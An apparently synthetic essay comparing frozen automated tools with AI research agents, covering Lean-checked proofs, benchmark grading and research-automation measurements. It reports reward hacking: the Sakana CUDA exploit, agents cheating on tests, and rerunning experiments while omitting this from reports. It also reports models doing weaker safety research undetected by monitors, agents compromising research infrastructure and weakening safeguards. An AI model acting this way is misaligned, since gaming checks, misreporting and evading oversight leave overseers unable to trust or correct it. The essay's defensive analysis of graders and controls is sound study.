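Khanna and his colleagues checked their proof themselves, while Anthropic and OpenAI used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker checks that every step follows from earlier steps and that the last step reaches the stated theorem, whoever wrote the proof.

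An automatic grader can establish that a theorem is correct before anyone understands why. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people still understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

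People still have to make sure that the formal theorem expresses what they meant. Consider two statements about 3-SAT:

- There is a fast program that gives the right answer for every formula.
- For every formula, there is a fast program that gives the right answer.

The first is a major theorem, but the second is trivial because the answer for any single formula is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. A designer who wrote the second by mistake could prove it in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof. The definitions need the same care, since a wrong definition of "fast" or "program" would also change the theorem.

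The 3-SAT proofs show how people deal with this in practice. Anthropic acknowledges in its notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", as Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so readers could check it. AI models had compared the formal proof with the paper, but a volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements himself.

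Szeider also read OpenAI's Lean version and found that it correctly states the intended result, but with a slightly weaker limit on running time than the paper gives, because the exponent has an extra factor of log log n. The weaker version also refutes the hypothesis, since √(log n) grows faster than (log log n)².

The Lean proofs also defined time differently from the papers. The proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers described a model closer to an ordinary computer. On November 6, Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher who works with Claude, reported machine checks that connect the two. He notes that the match between Lean's definition of the hypothesis and the textbook's "remains a reading, not a theorem".

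Formal definitions of running time take a lot of work. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a program that compares strings of bits and combines the results with a few ORs. Any computer scientist can see that it runs quickly, and he had not bothered to mention it in an earlier written proof. Proving it in Lean for a theoretical machine is very complicated. AI is making this work less of an obstacle. Before Fortnow published his post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result he had used as an example of one that lacked a formal proof.

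An AI can take over both searching for a proof and formalising it. A person can then spend a few hours on a short statement instead of months on the argument behind it, but they must know the subject well enough to notice an error in the statement, such as a misplaced "for every".

### Why the search does not freeze

People can use a finished proof without the agent that found it, but they need the agent again for the next problem. For example, the 3-SAT algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A programmer can translate a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, but Fortnow points out that the translation creates too many variables. If 100 cities became 10,000 variables, even an algorithm that took only 2^(n/10) steps for n variables would take 2^1000 steps, far more than the 2^100 or so that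 existing methods need.

A researcher also can't count on the same system to solve the next problem. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's October release settled 372 open problems, but that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received. Newer models will solve more of them by finding ideas that nobody could have written into a rule beforehand, since anyone who had those ideas would have had the solutions.

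AlphaEvolve is frozen only in the loose sense that a language model with fixed weights is. Engineers cannot predict what program it will produce by examining its loop, as they can predict where a scheduling formula will place a job by examining the formula. They have to check each new program before they can be confident in it.

People also have to use judgment during a search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. They learned from early results what was missing from their instructions, so writing the specification was part of the research. Anthropic's 3-SAT model worked without human input, but its problem already had an exact definition that researchers had used for decades.

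The frozen tool can therefore be separated from the agent after each search. An organisation could run the search on an isolated computer, check the winning program and release only that program. It would still use an agent for as long as it wanted new algorithms, but the agent would never need access to the systems that run them.

### When a program beats the grader but not the problem

A grader is also a frozen tool, and the search can adapt to exploit it. Suppose a grader times sorting programs on the same 20 lists. The fastest program might store the 20 sorted lists and print the right one, so it would get a perfect score but fail on any other list.

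Such a program may be rare among the models' proposals, but selection makes it likely to win. Imagine that one proposal in 10,000 exploits a flaw that makes it look 100 times faster, while honest improvements at most double the speed. After 10,000 proposals, the probability that the search has produced at least one such program is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000,

or about 63%. After 50,000 it is over 99%. The program takes first place as soon as it appears, and later proposals build on it. A thorough search is therefore more likely than a brief one to end with a useless program if the grader has a flaw.

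This happened to Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. It announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could turn ordinary machine-learning code into programs for Nvidia's graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times faster. Other programmers found that one of the fastest programs skipped the calculation and reused memory that still held earlier results. Such a program can pass the test if the grader computes the correct answer first and leaves it in memory that the program then reuses.

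Sakana apologised and said its system could also find other ways to exploit the benchmark, according to its correction in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company repaired the software that tests and times the programs and began revising its results. It said the repairs eliminated many of the loopholes. A simple defence against this trick is to overwrite the memory with meaningless numbers before each run.

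Wafer, a company that tests AI-written code for graphics chips, describes a similar failure. One program requested more fast memory than the chip allowed. Instead of stopping with an error, it read whatever data lay beyond the limit, and the grader accepted its output. Because that stray data changes from run to run, Wafer added a test that repeats the calculation and requires the answers to match bit for bit. The test catches this fault but would miss a program that copied the same leftover answer every time, so each repair covers only some of the ways an incorrect program can pass.

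More general defences have had mixed results. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating. Extra tests that the agents had not seen helped only a little, perhaps because honest programs can also fail them through ordinary bugs. Someone deciding whether to release a program, though, can reject it for failing these tests whatever the cause.

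*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls reward hacking a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly optimise code. Across thousands of runs, it compares the scores agents can see with their performance on tasks withheld from them.

Designers can also make the final check much more demanding than the one inside the search, because only the winner has to pass it. Scoring 50,000 candidates at one second each takes about 14 hours, while testing each for an hour would take nearly six years. The final check might include unfamiliar inputs, a different computer and an engineer reading the code. If the winner fails and the designers add the failed test to the grader, they need new tests for the next winner, because the search can now adapt to the old ones.

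## Open-ended research

Much research is open-ended, meaning that its results can change the question, the method and the standard of success. A specification written on the first day may therefore be out of date within a week. For example, a team trying to make a language model better at arithmetic may notice that it fails mainly on long problems, and spend the next month studying its memory instead. A search with an automatic grader, by contrast, keeps the same target from start to finish.

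AI development is the best-measured example, because AI companies keep records of what their agents do and several published figures in 2026.

### What the companies measured

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how the company measured success. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome could be established. The company updated its method and figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

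| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied with the type of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% also includes any tasks that agents completed with some help.

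OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, their overall success rate is 40% when researchers delegate equal numbers of each. It rises to 52%, with no improvement in the agents, when researchers delegate four easy tasks for every hard one. Counting only tasks with a known outcome probably also leaves out much of the open-ended work, because an afternoon's work that leads a researcher to a better question is hard to classify as a success or a failure.

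Two other companies used different measures. Google DeepMind found that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in October 2026, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. In September, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The two figures are compatible, since a project in which a person makes one small correction to every code change could count as fully steered by people under DeepMind's measure and as led by AI under Anthropic's.

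### What success and steering can show

An agent's success at a task is no evidence that a frozen tool could do it. During a training run, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, should gradually fall. A short program could raise an alarm whenever the loss rose by more than a set amount, and it might catch most of the problems that OpenAI's agents catch. But the agents may instead succeed because they read the logs and work out that one machine is sending corrupted data. The 79% figure is consistent with either explanation. To find out, engineers would have to compile the agents' successful work into a program and test it on later training runs, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did with phone alarms.

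Human intervention is equally weak evidence that an agent needed help. According to OpenAI, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck, the original request was vague, or they are bored of waiting. To tell how often help was needed, a company could withhold it from a random half of its tasks. If agents completed 60% of tasks with help and 55% without it, most of the interventions would have been unnecessary.

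People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that agents produce, but the amount of text is a poor measure of how much planning they do. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for the project may take thousands of lines.

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, applied a stricter standard: whether a model's work would be acceptable from an employee. Its October test gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that 65% is still a failed task, because someone has to find and correct the errors. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at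 work that involved judgment or learning a style from examples.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

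Epoch had already removed one task from the test because a model could do it. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### One project, and where its question changed

Epoch has also tested whether agents can complete a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors. Each agent had to invent a way to further train a language model that beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

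The project began with a question that a grader could answer, but the results raised others:

1. *Does the new method raise the score?* Sol's method did, by 35% as much as SDPO on a generous assessment.
2. *Is the gain real?* Training results vary by chance, and both agents had rerun nearly identical training and benefited from the lucky runs. Fable's method turned out not to improve performance at all.
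3. *Is the gain worth its cost?* Sol's method made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded the gains from reruns, it achieved only 15% of SDPO's improvement.
4. *Is the method new?* Sol seemed to have copied earlier methods that it had access to.

The third question became important only because the method was slow. If the method had been fast and improbably good, it would have raised a different question, such as whether the test problems had leaked into the training data. Epoch's researchers can now add a time limit and a fixed number of reruns to their instructions, but the next project may go wrong in a way that neither rule covers.

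A negative result can be even harder to interpret. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of newer models, and one of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the technique but gave up after several experiments failed. An experiment may fail because the idea is bad or because the code is wrong, and the two call for opposite next steps. The original paper had already shown that the idea worked, so the implementation or the settings were probably at fault. Someone testing a new idea would not have that evidence.

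*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same two cases, notes that most evaluations use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

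Together these tests cover only three research questions, and the strongest models of December 2026 are newer than the agents in the main SDPO comparison. The tests are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how long it will last. The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) already expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### Why a poor experiment can look sound

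In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs stopped before giving any answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A chart of the results would have looked normal. A reviewer would have to open some of the failed runs and notice that the text broke off to discover the mistake.

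Reruns are even harder to detect, because the report may contain no false statement. In its working notes, Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report entirely. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

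A calculation with invented figures shows how much this practice matters. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas really work. A test detects a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. On average it approves 8 good ideas and 4.5 bad ones, so about a third of its approvals are wrong. Now suppose an agent tests every idea five times and reports only the best result. The chance of approving a useless idea rises to

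1 − 0.95^5,

or about 23%. The agent now approves nearly all 10 good ideas along with about 20 bad ones, so two-thirds of its approvals are wrong. A faster agent produces more of these reports, and somebody has to repeat the experiments to find out which to believe.

Checking a research result can take nearly as much work as producing it, whereas Lean can check a proof without repeating the search that found it. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects in which agents updated old scientific programs. In these projects, much of the researchers' work shifted from writing code to verifying its results.

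A second AI could do some of this checking, but it may share the first one's faults. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people. The same month, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to detect GPT-6 Astra doing weaker work on safety research than on comparable tasks.

### Whether new fields require a changing learner

All the agents in these tests had frozen weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this is a limitation that more context or better notes will not fix. In his view, learning a new field over several years changes the learner, and a model with frozen weights cannot imitate that change.

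One of Byrnes's examples is a program that learns the video game Breakout. It starts by moving at random and improves over a million training steps, each of which adjusts its weights. Suppose a second network learns to imitate the program's whole history, and engineers then freeze the second network's weights. To keep improving as the program would, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those adjustments using only its activations. Byrnes thinks it could copy good play it had seen but could not continue learning. He suggests testing such claims by ending the records the imitator learns from well before the program reaches its best play. If the imitator then played better than anything in those records, it would have learned how to learn.

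His other example is a language model trained on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed. The model then receives several textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. The subject's concepts build on one another, so a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication cannot understand eigenvectors. A model processes its context through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. Byrnes thinks this is too few steps to build the whole subject from nothing, and the weights have not changed when the model starts on the next token.

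He thinks writing notes would not help, because the notes amount to another textbook. If a mathematician could send her notes back to her younger self, they would save little work, since she would still have needed weeks of study to understand them.

Critics reply that a model can extend its reasoning by writing. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run up to a million layers in sequence. It can write down an insight from a late layer and process that sentence from the first layer onward, and training could teach it to write sentences it can use easily. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most about 17 bits, so the model has to compress what it has understood into words and then unpack them. The critics concede that current models are bad at learning this way, but they consider it plausible that larger models or more training will improve it. They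 also doubt that automating AI research requires anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many easy improvements left to find.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The proofs of autumn 2026 are evidence that models with fixed weights can find important ideas. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm supports the critics' view that long written reasoning can achieve a great deal. These results are consistent with Byrnes's argument, because he thinks that models are good at using concepts from their training, which included many from complexity theory. A more direct test would be whether a model can invent a concept in one project and use it fluently five projects later, without having learned it in training.

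### Learning between releases, or all the time

If Byrnes is right, a company could still regularly retrain its model on what earlier versions discovered, so the series of versions would learn even though each version is frozen. Models do pick up new research this way. Newer models had memorised details of SDPO within months of its publication, but Owen and Bye found that they still did not match the original paper's results.

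Whether releases are frequent enough depends on how many discoveries have to build on one another. Suppose a line of research needs five new concepts, each of which takes two weeks to invent, and a model can build on a concept only after learning it in training. If the next release comes two months after each invention, the work takes about a year. Someone who absorbed each concept while inventing it would need ten weeks. Weekly releases would reduce the total to 15 weeks, but engineers would then have only a week to retrain and check each version. In a field that produces one fundamental concept every few years, a release every two months would be enough.

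The company also has to decide what the next version should learn. In mathematics, a proof checker can discard wrong results before retraining. If an agent's reports contain mistaken findings and results from lucky reruns, a version trained on those reports could learn the errors as facts. Byrnes goes further and doubts that language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights without outside help, no matter how often they retrained.

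Other researchers are trying to let a model's weights change during use. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to read a document and produce a small set of changes to a language model's weights, without a slow training run for each document. Byrnes does not think this is the kind of learning he has in mind. Some of his critics suggest that much larger sets of changes might be enough for a model to learn a new field. In the tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, changing the weights added little to what the model gained by rereading its earlier attempts, but those tasks did not require new concepts.

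A model that kept changing its weights would no longer be the model that people had tested. Its developers could save the changes and test them each night before putting them into use, much as Libratus's developers repaired its poker strategy overnight. The model in use could then change only as often as they ran the tests, and testers would need to know what to look for in a model that had just learned something they did not know.

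The dispute makes little difference to separation. If Byrnes is wrong, a model with fixed weights may be able to do open-ended research, but it will choose its next experiment as it goes. Nobody could inspect those choices beforehand, so the model would still be an agent. If he is right, the model's weights have to change too.

In either case, people need to limit what a research agent can affect, because unlike a program that plots charts, it can tamper with the systems around it. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs the software environments used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. EconoTimes reports that two of the company's coding agents also weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

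### Dividing research into smaller jobs

Drexler expected that separate services could carry out research without one agent pursuing a broad goal. Several recent attempts to describe research partly support him. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far each can be automated. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks from language model research, such as constructing and filtering training data.

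On this view, one system reads earlier papers, another proposes ideas, a third runs experiments and a fourth reviews the results. Each has a limited job that people can test separately. The reviewer doesn't need to know which idea the proposer favoured, and not knowing removes one motive for approving it. Epoch's charts show that an organisation can hand over a small job before any model can do the whole job.

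Some of these jobs suit frozen tools. Once a team has decided how to score a model, a program can calculate the score the same way for every experiment, and an agent cannot change the calculation to improve its result. Other programs can start training runs, record every attempt and stop a run that exceeds its budget.

But a limited job may still require an agent. OpenAI classified its agents' work using categories from Ho, which begin with deciding what to work on and what to continue. Listing these decisions as a category does not make it easier to write a rule for them. When Fable 5.1's experiments failed, some part of the system had to choose between correcting the code and dropping the idea, no matter how many services shared the work.

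A fixed sequence of services also performs badly when a late result casts doubt on an early step. If the reviewer finds that 22% of runs returned no answer, the work should go back to the system that set the output limit. If it finds that the idea is ten years old, the work should go back to the proposer. A designer can plan both routes in advance. But when a result casts doubt on the whole research question, the only obvious place to send the work is to a person or agent who understands the whole project.

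OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, much as waiting for approval does in Gwern's argument about speed. If those tasks are choosing questions and interpreting results, almost all of the remaining work will be judgment.

### A search for a drug

Laboratory research follows a similar pattern, although experiments take longer and people usually have to carry them out. In 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, a system of AI agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the medical literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to absorb and digest waste. It then suggested drugs, people tested them on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data.

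One drug, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells absorb more. In response to this result, Robin proposed an experiment to find out which genes the drug had affected. The data showed increased activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also suggested more drugs for a second round of tests, including ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use. According to FutureHouse, nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before.

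A frozen tool could have done parts of this project. A program can measure how much the cells absorb, and a robot could test every approved drug in the same way without reading any papers. A designer could also have written the rule "whenever a drug works, measure its effect on genes", since biologists often take that step. A rule for deciding whether ABCA1 explains the drug's effect, or whether the finding deserves another month of work, would be much harder to write. Robin's success also depended on a convenient substitute for the real goal. Researchers can test within days whether a drug makes cells in a dish absorb more waste, but they need patients to find out whether it protects sight.

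Automated laboratories can misread their results too. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Its software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. One problem was that a known material with a disordered arrangement of atoms can produce a pattern very like that of a new, ordered one. The robots may have mixed and heated the powders exactly as planned, in which case checking their movements would not have revealed the error.

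Medicine partly remedies such mistakes by freezing the last stage of research. Before a large clinical trial begins, its organisers write down which outcome they will measure, how many patients they will recruit and how they will analyse the data, so that nobody can choose the outcome or analysis after seeing the results. AI research could adopt the same practice. An agent would explore freely within its restrictions, then register one method and a number of runs. A program that the agent could not alter would carry out those runs on new data and report every result.
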